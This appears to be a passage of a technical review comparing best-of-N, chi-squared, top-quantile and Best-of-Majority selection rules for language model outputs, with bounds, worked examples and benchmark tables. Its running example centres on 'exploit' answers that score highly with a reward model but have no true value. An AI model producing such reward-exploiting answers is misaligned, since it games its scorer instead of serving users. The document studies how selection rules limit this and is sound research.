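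Caution should therefore hurt accuracy most when the base policy is often wrong but the reward model scores right answers above wrong ones. Mistral-7B with ArmoRM fits this description. Best-of-N raised its GSM8K accuracy by a relative 64%, so the base policy must have been right less than 62% of the time. This is also the only case where the chi-squared rule did clearly worse than best-of-N.

That loss was probably avoidable. If β is small enough, only the highest-scoring answer in the pool has a positive weight. The program then returns that answer, either by accepting it or by accepting nothing and falling back on best-of-N. With a full search over β, the chi-squared rule should therefore never do much worse than best-of-N at the same N. The team evidently didn't try small enough values of β for this combination, perhaps because the best β depends on the scale of each reward model's scores.

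Huang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that their rule may be too conservative when the reward model already underestimates the true reward by a large margin, because the penalty then adds unneeded caution. The tables clearly support the criticism in one case. In the other comparisons with good reward models, any harm from the rule was too small to measure. The tables can't be used to test the claim about moderate N, because every entry uses 8,192 answers.

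Sriraman and Block go further, writing that optimally tuned best-of-N "mostly outperformed" the chi-squared rule, in either quality or the number of samples needed. They make this remark in the introduction to a theoretical paper and report no new experiments to support it. We can partially test the claim using the minimum for tuned best-of-N, which replaces every negative best-of-N result with zero. Against this minimum, the chi-squared rule is still ahead in 25 of the 44 comparisons, tied in one and behind in 18. The true figures for tuned best-of-N may well be higher, so the claim could be correct. But most of the differences are within the noise, and the tables support "matched" much better than "outperformed". Huang and colleagues themselves describe the two rules as similar when N is properly tuned.

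The criticism doesn't come from a rival group. Adam Block is a co-author of all three papers.

### A comparison by another group

Hsu and colleagues at JPMorganChase compared the rules on the same three benchmarks, with the same four reward models and three of the same base policies. They generated 4,096 answers per prompt, tested values of N up to 1,024, and averaged the results over 10 trials. They also included soft best-of-N, which chooses an answer at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward score.

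Both versions of best-of-N improved at first, then typically lost accuracy as N grew. The chi-squared rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early, which fits the criticism that it is conservative. The team found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, where a separate reward model was used in place of human judges.

This is weaker support than it appears, because the early plateau might come from the main text's formula for the rule, which omits the threshold λ. That formula makes each answer's weight proportional to its score, so the strength of the penalty cancels out and tuning it would have no effect.

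Across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, Hsu and colleagues found large differences in how closely the top scores clustered near the maximum, which suggests that one setting will not suit every prompt. They argue that when high scores are rare, a cautious rule will miss most of the available gain, much as in the example where the base policy is right only 5% of the time.

Neither group tested a base policy or reward model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Better reward models might make the chi-squared rule less useful, since its clear gains came only with OASST. But harder tasks could expose new errors in the scores.

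## Does the verdict change when answers are judged by win rate?

Huang and colleagues proved that even well-tuned best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee on expected true reward. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal when judged by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the base policy, counting ties as half. They also changed how they measure the reward model's error and the base policy's coverage, and those changes matter as much as the switch to win rate.

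In the running example, a good answer beats ordinary answers and exploits, which together make up 71% of the base policy's output, and ties with the other 29%, so its win rate is 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 85.5%. An ordinary answer has a win rate of 36% and an exploit 0.5%. With these win rates, best-of-N has the following results.

| N | Expected true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 50.0% |
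| 7 | 0.721 | 75.6% |
| 50 | 0.484 | 51.9% |
| 500 | 0.005 | 1.1% |

Best-of-N still does very badly when N is too large, but the decline comes later under win rate. Performance peaks at N = 9 instead of N = 7, and best-of-N starts doing worse than a random draw at N = 54 instead of N = 32.

### Objections to squared error

Sriraman and Block object that rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choices. Multiplying every score in the example by ten would raise ε_RM² from 0.01 to about 30. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this view by proving that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever the size of its scores. It also shows that the size matters in reinforcement learning, where a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

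The other objection is that reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody observes the true rewards that squared error requires. Comparisons are also a poor way to measure large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers the worse of two answers about once in 22,000 comparisons if their rewards differ by 10, and once in 60,000 if they differ by 11. Telling these two cases apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons, and the number grows exponentially with the difference in reward. Sriraman and Block even question whether the true reward exists as anything more than a ranking if people only ever compare answers.

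### Counting misranked pairs

Their alternative is the pairwise error, which measures how often the reward model misranks two random answers from the base policy. For a reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is higher than r(y′), ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Then

ε_pw = E over y, y′ from π_ref of |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|.

A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair tied under only one of the two functions counts as ½. In the running example, the reward model reverses a pair whenever exactly one of the two answers is an exploit, so ε_pw = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

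A low pairwise error does not imply a low squared error, or the reverse. Suppose the ordinary answers in the example differed only slightly in true reward, and the reward model ranked them at random. The squared error would hardly change, but ε_pw would rise to about 0.26, because the reward model would misrank half of the pairs made up of two ordinary answers, which are 49% of all pairs. None of these mistakes would affect the choice between good answers and exploits. So ε_pw, like ε_RM², is a crude guide to how well selection will work.

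### Coverage as missing probability

In place of the coverage coefficient C, Sriraman and Block use the E_M divergence, the expected amount by which the comparison policy's density ratio exceeds a limit M:

E_M = E over y from π_ref of [ max(π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M, 0) ].

E_M is the share of the comparison policy's output that a rule can't reproduce if the rule's density ratio never exceeds M. For example, the policy that returns only good answers has a density ratio of 3.45. A rule limited to M = 2 can return good answers at most 58% of the time, so E₂ = 0.42. E_M is zero once M reaches 3.45.

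*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* shows that a program that can only draw from the base policy needs at least M samples to imitate a policy to within a given error, where M is the limit at which E_M falls to that error.

### Why best-of-N is optimal on this measure

Regret now means the comparison policy's win rate minus the selection rule's. For best-of-N, Sriraman and Block prove that

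regret ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

As in Huang and colleagues' bound, the two terms are the costs of overoptimization and of missing good answers.

The proof uses the same kind of imaginary helper as Huang and colleagues' proof, but converts scores into quality differently. If a rule never returns any answer more than M times as often as the base policy does, misranked pairs come up at most M times as often, so the rule's true win rate differs from the win rate implied by the scores by at most M·ε_pw. For best-of-N, this ratio is at most N, so the difference is at most N·ε_pw.

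The steps of the proof also give a bound with explicit constants. For every M,

regret ≤ E_M + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·exp(−N/M).

With M = 3.45 and N = 7, this bound limits regret to 0.273 in the running example, so best-of-7 must have a win rate of at least 58%. The true win rate is 75.6%, but the bound is still enough to prove that selection beats a random draw, which Huang and colleagues' theorem could not do for this example.

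No rule can do better in general. Sriraman and Block show that, for any rule and any base policy whose output is spread over enough different answers, there is a case where

regret ≥ a constant × the smallest value of (M·ε + E_M) over all M,

where ε is an upper limit on the pairwise error. To construct it, they note that a rule's density ratio averages 1 under the base policy, so at least half of the base policy's output must have a ratio of 2 or less. They pick a small set of answers from that half, make it the only good set and give every answer the same score. If the set has probability 1%, the rule returns it at most 2% of the time. A comparison policy that returns it 20% of the time then has a win rate at least 9 percentage points higher, although ε_pw is only 0.0099.

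They also prove that best-of-N uses about as few samples as possible. Suppose the reward model is perfect and good answers have probability 1/M. A rule can't return a good answer it hasn't drawn, so any rule's regret after N samples is at least ½·(1 − 1/M)^N. With M = 100, any rule needs at least 230 samples to bring this bound below 0.05.

These results are useful only if the reward model is accurate. The error terms in the explicit bound total at least 2·ε_pw, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement over a random draw if ε_pw is 0.25 or more. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models disagreed with about 30% of human comparisons. Some of that disagreement was probably noise in the human choices, so ε_pw may have been lower, but it would have to be a few percent before the theorem allowed much selection.

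### Returning a random answer from the top

Since too large an N still hurts best-of-N, Sriraman and Block propose a rule with a separate setting, M, for how selective it is:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Keep the top N/M, rounded up, and break ties at random.
3. Return one of these answers at random.

They derive this rule by replacing the chi-squared penalty in the chi-squared rule's objective with R_max·E_M. The new penalty is zero as long as no density ratio exceeds M. Above M, it is at least as large as any possible gain in score. The best policy therefore returns only the top-scoring 1/M of the base policy's output, and returns each of those answers M times as often as the base policy does, which brings their total probability to 1.

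The rule's regret satisfies

regret ≲ E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

N now appears only in a term that shrinks, because the rule keeps at least N/M answers and picks one of them uniformly at random. Any one answer in the pool therefore has at most an M/N chance of being returned. If each sample has probability p of being an exploit, the pool contains N·p exploits on average, and the rule returns one with probability at most M·p. Drawing more samples adds exploits to the pool, but it also adds other answers to the group the rule chooses from. Best-of-N keeps only one answer, so the corresponding upper bound is N·p.

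The table shows results for the running example when N is very large. The allowed regret is E_M + 2M·ε_pw, the version of the bound with explicit constants.

| Answers kept | M | Exploits returned | Expected true reward | Win rate | Regret allowed | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2 | 2% | 0.664 | 64.0% | 0.499 | 0.215 |
| Top 30% | 3.33 | 3.3% | 0.773 | 82.7% | 0.165 | 0.028 |
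| Top 10% | 10 | 10% | 0.720 | 77.0% | 0.396 | 0.085 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0.5% | 3.960 | 0.850 |

The top 30% is the best choice because it contains all the good answers and all the exploits, but no ordinary answers. Its expected true reward of 0.773 is higher than the chi-squared rule's best result of 0.757. The top 10% does about as well as best-of-7, and the top 1% contains only exploits. As with β in the chi-squared rule, drawing more samples can't make up for a badly chosen M.

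The right M also varies between prompts. If only 5% of answers were good and 94% were ordinary, keeping the top 30% would give an expected true reward of 0.533, barely above the 0.510 of a random draw, while keeping the top 6% would give 0.667. To choose M, a developer would need to know roughly how often the base policy answers well, which is much the same information needed to choose N or β.

With a moderate N, the rule comes fairly close to its limit. If N = 100 and the rule keeps the top 30 answers, its expected true reward is 0.755, compared with 0.293 for best-of-100.

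Increasing N always improves the bound but can lower the win rate, even though Sriraman and Block call the rule monotone in N. Suppose that the reward model is perfect, no two answers tie and M = 10. With N = 10, the rule returns the best of 10 answers, for a win rate of 90.9%. With N = 11, it rounds 1.1 up to 2 and returns one of the best two, so the win rate falls to 87.5%. The win rate then approaches 95% as N grows, with a similar but smaller drop each time the rule starts to keep another answer. Choosing N as a multiple of M avoids these drops.

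Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015, before its use with language models, as a safer way for software agents to choose actions, and called it quantilization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains in *New paper* (2015) that an agent choosing at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most ten times that of the distribution it draws from. This bound again follows from the limit on the density ratio. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way, but found that it behaves poorly when an agent uses it repeatedly in a game.

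Sriraman and Block report no experiments, so their paper provides no evidence of how the rule performs with real reward models. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need protection against a large N, because both rules require tuning. They also acknowledge that their rule may be too conservative in practice.

### How the chi-squared rule can do much worse

Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's regret in win rate can be any number of times larger than the top-quantile rule's, even with the best β. Their proof uses three kinds of answer, which are illustrated below with example numbers.

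| Kind of answer | Share of base policy's output | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 19.9% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model ranks almost every pair correctly (ε_pw = 0.002). If the top-quantile rule keeps the top 20%, it returns an exploit 0.5% of the time and has a win rate of 89.6%, compared with 90.1% for always returning an excellent answer. The chi-squared rule's weights depend on the gaps between scores, so even at its best β it weights an exploit 20 times as heavily as an excellent answer. It returns exploits 9.1% of the time and has a win rate of 81.8%, and its regret is about 18 times that of the top-quantile rule. If the excellent answers scored 0.001 instead of 0.05, the chi-squared rule would not beat a random draw at any β, but the top-quantile rule would be unaffected.

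The chi-squared rule also has the lower expected true reward here, 0.909 against 0.995, so the example illustrates a problem with badly spaced scores more than one with win rate. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on squared error, because that error is 0.38 here, too large for their theorem to guarantee anything. Most of the gap would disappear if a program replaced each score with its percentile among the base policy's answers before applying the chi-squared rule. With a suitable β, this would reduce the share of exploits to 0.6%.

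### Why both results can be true

Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-N involve rare answers with large errors in their scores. Such errors can greatly reduce expected true reward while barely changing the win rate. Suppose 98% of answers have a true reward of 0.1, 1% have 0.11, and 1% have 1. The reward model swaps the top two groups, which gives a pairwise error of only 0.0002. A rule that returns the top-scoring 1% then has an expected true reward of 0.11 instead of 1. Its win rate falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%, because an answer with a reward of 0.11 still beats nearly everything the base policy produces.

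Sriraman and Block prove that a small ε_pw can't limit regret in expected true reward if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying all true rewards by a million leaves every comparison unchanged but makes any loss of reward a million times larger.

Win rate is only part of the explanation, however. Almost the same proof works for expected true reward, with rewards between 0 and 1, if the reward model's error is measured by average absolute error, E|r̂ − r*|, instead of squared error. A rule whose density ratio never exceeds M can increase this average by at most a factor of M. The hard case for the lower bound also carries over, because its true rewards are all 0 or 1. Best-of-N is then optimal for expected true reward as well, up to a logarithm.

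The average absolute error in the running example is 0.01. At M = 3.45, the corresponding bound guarantees the top-quantile rule an expected true reward of at least 0.731 when N is large. Huang and colleagues' simplified bound, which uses squared error, guaranteed the chi-squared rule only 0.429. Absolute error is better suited to this example because a few scores are very wrong, whereas squared error works better when many scores are slightly wrong.

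In a talk abstract, Block writes that seemingly contradictory conclusions about best-of-N "can all be correct" because they depend on the objective. Block also warns that a guarantee about expected reward doesn't rule out a poor win rate.

### When to use each measure

When answers are simply right or wrong, accuracy and win rate rank selection rules identically. If the base policy is right with probability p and the selected answer is right with probability a, the selected answer's win rate against the base policy is ½ + (a − p)/2. A gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy therefore raises the win rate by 5 points.

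Win rate is the natural choice when comparisons are the only data. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that only win rate respects both people's preferences and how often a model produces each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, averaging reward is equivalent to averaging the log-odds of winning instead of the chance of winning. Raising an answer's chance of beating a fixed opponent from 50% to 99% adds 4.6 to its reward, and raising it from 99% to 99.99% adds another 4.6. Few developers would value these two improvements equally, and the second would be very hard to measure.

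Expected true reward is the better measure when some mistakes are much more harmful than others. Suppose exploits in the running example had a true reward of −10 instead of 0, perhaps because they gave dangerous medical advice. The pairwise error and every win rate would stay the same. Returning a random answer from the top 30% would still win 82.7% of the time, so a developer who looked only at win rates would choose this rule over a random draw. But the rule would be more harmful, with an expected true reward of 0.44 compared with 0.48 for a random draw.

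Using expected reward in such cases requires knowing how much people care, and comparisons may not reveal it. Suppose 60 people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while 40 people value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60% of comparisons, but B has the higher average value, 0.70 against 0.36. If the 60 people instead valued A at 1 and B at 0, the comparisons would look the same, but A would have the higher average value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point in general. It also shows that Bradley–Terry reward learning without a penalty for drift leads to the Borda winner, the answer that does best on average against the alternatives in the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves. Choosing A in the first case gives a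 distortion of about 1.9.

Win rates also depend on the opponent, which in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval is a strong model rather than the base policy. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case by assuming that the opponent gives no answer more than L times as often as the base policy does. The error term is then L times larger. With L = 10 and M = 3.45, the explicit bound guarantees nothing in the running example. A strong model will often write answers that a small base policy almost never produces, so L could be far larger than 10. The top-quantile rule may also need more samples, because its 1/N term becomes √(M/N). With M = 10 and N = 1,000, that term rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The opponent's answers might all score close to the cutoff, and small random changes in the cutoff can then decide many comparisons.

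*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* allows for preferences that no reward function can describe. Its Best-of-Nash method uses a preference model to compare every pair of answers in the pool, then picks one at random, with probabilities set so that no single answer in the pool is expected to beat the random pick. For 100 answers, this takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but it depends on a coverage coefficient that must account for the rarest answer the base policy can give. For long texts, that coefficient would be extremely large. In tests on three preference datasets, the method substantially outperformed the base policy.

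## Can the number of times an answer recurs show whether its score is safe to trust?

The chi-squared and top-quantile rules limit how far selection can concentrate on rare answers, but neither estimates how rare a particular answer is. When answers are short and easy to compare, a program can estimate an answer's frequency by counting how often it recurs. If 30 of 100 sampled solutions to a math problem give 42 as the final answer, the base policy probably reaches 42 about 30% of the time.

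Di and colleagues build their selection rule, Best-of-Majority, on these counts. It works as follows:

1. Draw N solutions and group those with the same final answer.
2. Calculate each answer's frequency, its share of the N solutions.
3. Drop every answer whose frequency is below a threshold α.
4. Return the k remaining answers with the highest scores, or all of them if fewer than k remain.

If no answer reaches the threshold, the algorithm as written returns nothing. Scorio, an open-source library of selection rules, ignores the threshold in that case.

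### Why common answers have safer scores

The reward model's mean squared error, ε_RM², weights each answer's squared error by its probability under the base policy. A single answer can't contribute more than the total, so

|r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ ε_RM / √π_ref(y).

If ε_RM is small, therefore, only a rare answer's score can be far wrong. This limit on the error is a valid pessimism penalty Γ, and computing it requires no ensemble or features. Best-of-Majority uses it more crudely, by dropping every answer for which the limit is too large.

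Di and colleagues also argue informally that the reward model was probably trained on few examples of answers that the base policy rarely gives. Whether this is true depends on where the training examples came from, but the inequality holds either way.

Suppose 100 solutions to a problem give the final answers below. The right answer, 42, has a true reward of 1, and all the others have a true reward of 0. If the frequencies equal the true probabilities, ε_RM is about 0.18.

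| Final answer | Times seen | Score | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 42 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Seven others | 3 each | 0.10 | No useful limit |
| 17 | 1 | 0.97 | No useful limit |

Majority voting returns 36, the most common answer. Best-of-N returns 17, which has the top score but appeared only once. Best-of-Majority with α = 0.05 and k = 1 drops 17 and returns 42. The answer 42 must be right, because the error limit means its true reward is at least 0.56, and the only possible values are 0 and 1.

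Now suppose that 17 is the right answer and that 42 scores only 0.3. The reward model is about as accurate as before (ε_RM is 0.22), and it gives a high score only to the right answer. Best-of-N returns 17, but Best-of-Majority still filters out 17 before the ranking and returns 42, so returning more answers wouldn't help.

Drawing more samples at the same threshold wouldn't help either. If the base policy reaches the right answer, 17, in 1% of solutions, its frequency will settle near 1%, well below the 5% threshold. But a larger pool makes a lower threshold useful. At N = 100, a threshold of 1% keeps every answer that appears even once. At N = 2,000, a threshold of α = 0.0075 requires an answer to appear 15 times. The right answer would pass about 90% of the time, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would almost never pass.

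The rule does very well in the running example if each kind of answer corresponds to one final answer. With α = 0.05 and k = 1, its expected true reward is 0.721 at N = 7 (where the filter removes nothing), 0.789 at N = 50 and 0.800 at N = 500. By N = 500, the expected true reward of best-of-N is close to zero. But if the good answers were split among 29 different final answers, each with a probability of 1%, the filter would drop all of them at large enough N and the rule would return an ordinary answer.

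### Returning several answers

Best-of-Majority can return more than one answer because Di and colleagues designed it for pass@k, where an attempt succeeds if at least one of k answers is right. This suits tasks where someone can check a short list, for example by running k candidate programs. In benchmark reports, pass@k usually refers to k random samples, but Best-of-Majority chooses its k answers from a larger pool of N.

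A short list of answers could include some correct ones that are missed when selecting only one. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 80 solutions to each of 186 competition math problems from four configurations of recent models. Depending on the configuration, at least one solution was right for 73% to 95% of the problems. When a language model scored each solution without seeing the reference answer, the top-scoring solution was right 8 to 16 percentage points less often.

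The guarantee for Best-of-Majority assumes that one answer, y*, is best and has a true reward of 1. The coverage coefficient is then simply C* = 1/π_ref(y*), so a right answer with a probability of 4% gives C* = 25. Regret is 1 minus the expected true reward of the best answer on the list. With α = 3/(4C*), Di and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ ε_opt + √(4C*·ε_RM²/k) + 5C*·exp(−N/(32C*)),

where ε_opt is the error in the right answer's own score.

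The threshold is three-quarters of the right answer's probability. With enough samples, the right answer passes and any answer whose true probability is below 1/(4C*) fails. If the right answer passes but is not among the k selected, all k selected answers must have scored at least as high. Their squared errors, weighted by probability, sum to at most ε_RM², so they can't all be badly overrated. At least one has an error of no more than √(4C*·ε_RM²/k), which gives the second term.

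The last term is the chance that the counts mislead the filter, and it vanishes quickly as N grows. Once N reaches about 16C*·log(kC*/ε_RM²), regret is of the order of

ε_opt + √(C*·ε_RM²/k).

This matches, up to a constant factor, Di and colleagues' lower bound for every rule that returns k answers. For a single answer with C* = 25 and ε_RM = 0.01, the formula for N gives about 5,000 samples, mostly because its constants are loose. With 500 samples, a right answer with a probability of 4% passes the 3% threshold about 90% of the time, and with 2,000, more than 99% of the time.

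For a single answer, well-tuned best-of-N has about the same guarantee as Best-of-Majority, apart from logarithmic factors. The advantage of Best-of-Majority is that N can be as large as the budget allows, but the developer has to choose α, and the ideal α depends on how often the base policy finds the right answer. As with the chi-squared rule, drawing more samples can still make the result worse. The filter removes nothing until N exceeds 1/α, and a right answer with a probability slightly below α may pass by luck in a small pool but fail in a large one.

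### Why voting and best-of-N don't scale in the same way

As the number of samples N grows, the answer frequencies approach the base policy's probabilities, so majority voting returns the policy's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* and measure the effect on MATH-500, using 256 solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems, but the majority vote was right for only 45%, and its accuracy had nearly stopped improving by N = 64. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the accuracy of both voting and reward-model selection stops improving after several hundred samples, even though larger pools continue to include right answers to more problems.

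Weighting each vote by its score helps if the reward model is better than random, but *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that accuracy still converges to a limit set by the language model and the reward model. Di and colleagues prove that weighted voting can fail even when every score is correct. Suppose the right answer, worth 1, has a probability of 4%, three mediocre answers worth 0.5 have 16% each, and a single worthless answer has the remaining 48%. Weighted voting then gives every mediocre answer twice the weight of the right one. A list of three contains only mediocre answers, so the regret is 0.5 however large N is. Best-of-Majority with α = 3% would return the right answer first.

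Best-of-N fails for the opposite reason, since it ignores frequency. In Di and colleagues' hard case for k = 3 and N = 1,000, six overrated answers share 1.2% of the base policy's output. The pool usually contains at least three of them, enough to fill the three-answer list and push out the right answer. As in the single-answer case, such answers can be rarer and more badly overrated when N is larger. Each of the six would appear only about twice in 1,000 samples, so a 1% threshold would almost always remove them.

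Di and colleagues couldn't prove that best-of-N benefits from a larger k as much as Best-of-Majority does, and they suspect no such proof exists.

### Experiments on math problems

Di and colleagues tested the rules with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the base policy and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They drew 2,000 solutions per problem for GSM8K and 500 for MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. A program grouped mathematically equivalent answers, and each group's score was the average of its solutions' scores. The table shows the percentage of problems with a correct answer on the list.

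| Rule | GSM8K, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 10 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 10 | AIME24, k = 1 | AIME24, k = 3 | AIME24, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.7 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 93.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 85.3 | 92.7 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 85.3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
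| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

With a single answer (k = 1), Best-of-Majority beat best-of-N on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points at every threshold shown. Its gain over majority voting on MATH-500 was at most one point. On AIME24, majority voting did much worse than the other rules, but Best-of-Majority and best-of-N were within one problem of each other at k = 1. The tables have no error margins, and differences of one or two AIME24 problems could easily be noise.

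The advantage over best-of-N mostly disappeared with longer lists, although the theory predicts that Best-of-Majority benefits fully from a larger k. This is probably because the theorem sets α for each problem according to how often the base policy produces the right answer, while the experiments used the same α for every problem in a test. On AIME24 with k = 10, raising α from 0 to 0.015 reduced the number of solved problems from 22 to 18. A right answer that passes the filter can only move up the ranking, so the filter must have discarded the right answer to at least four problems.

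Di and colleagues also varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, and voting stayed low. Best-of-Majority was ahead of both from N = 200 onwards and didn't decline much. They set the threshold α to 0.005 except at N = 100, where that would have kept every answer. There they used 0.015, which removed answers seen only once.

The version of best-of-N in these tests averages the scores of solutions with the same final answer. This makes it safer than the usual version, because averaging dilutes the effect of a single overrated solution. The usual version might have done worse, particularly at large N. Results were broadly similar with a weaker reward model on AIME24 and with a smaller base policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, though with the smaller policy, on GSM8K, Best-of-Majority only matched best-of-N.

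### Combining counts and scores without a threshold

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that avoids choosing α. The rule repeatedly draws m solutions from the pool of N, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring solution in each draw. It then returns the answer it recorded most often. With m = 10 in the first 100-sample case, the rule records 42 in 88% of the draws and 17 in 10%, so it returns 42.

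The method depends on m being much smaller than N. If m equals N, the pool's top-scoring solution appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins every draw it appears in, so the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore choose m automatically. Their rule beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, base policy and reward model. With m = 10, the rule would still get the second 100-sample case wrong, because the scores are in the same order as in the first case and 42 again wins most often.

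### What counting can't do

An answer that the base policy gives often can still be wrong. Counting works best when the mistakes differ. Bay and Yearick found that the right answer was in the majority for only 20% of their MATH-500 problems but was the most common answer for 45%, because the wrong solutions ended in many different answers. When many solutions make the same mistake, the wrong answer passes the filter, and only the reward model can reject it.

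The rule also needs a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same. If a program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, it splits their count and may drop both. Essays are much harder to compare, because two samples almost never match word for word. Each would have a frequency of 1/N, so the filter would keep either all of them or none.

Grouping essays by meaning doesn't solve this. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested a voting rule that groups similar texts and returns the most central one from the largest group. They drew up to 64 answers per prompt from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Voting improved accuracy on math problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, but it raised the quality of open-ended answers by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the open-ended answers to a prompt fell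 into one group. Best-of-Majority would keep that whole group, and the counts could not be used to distinguish a good essay from an overrated one.
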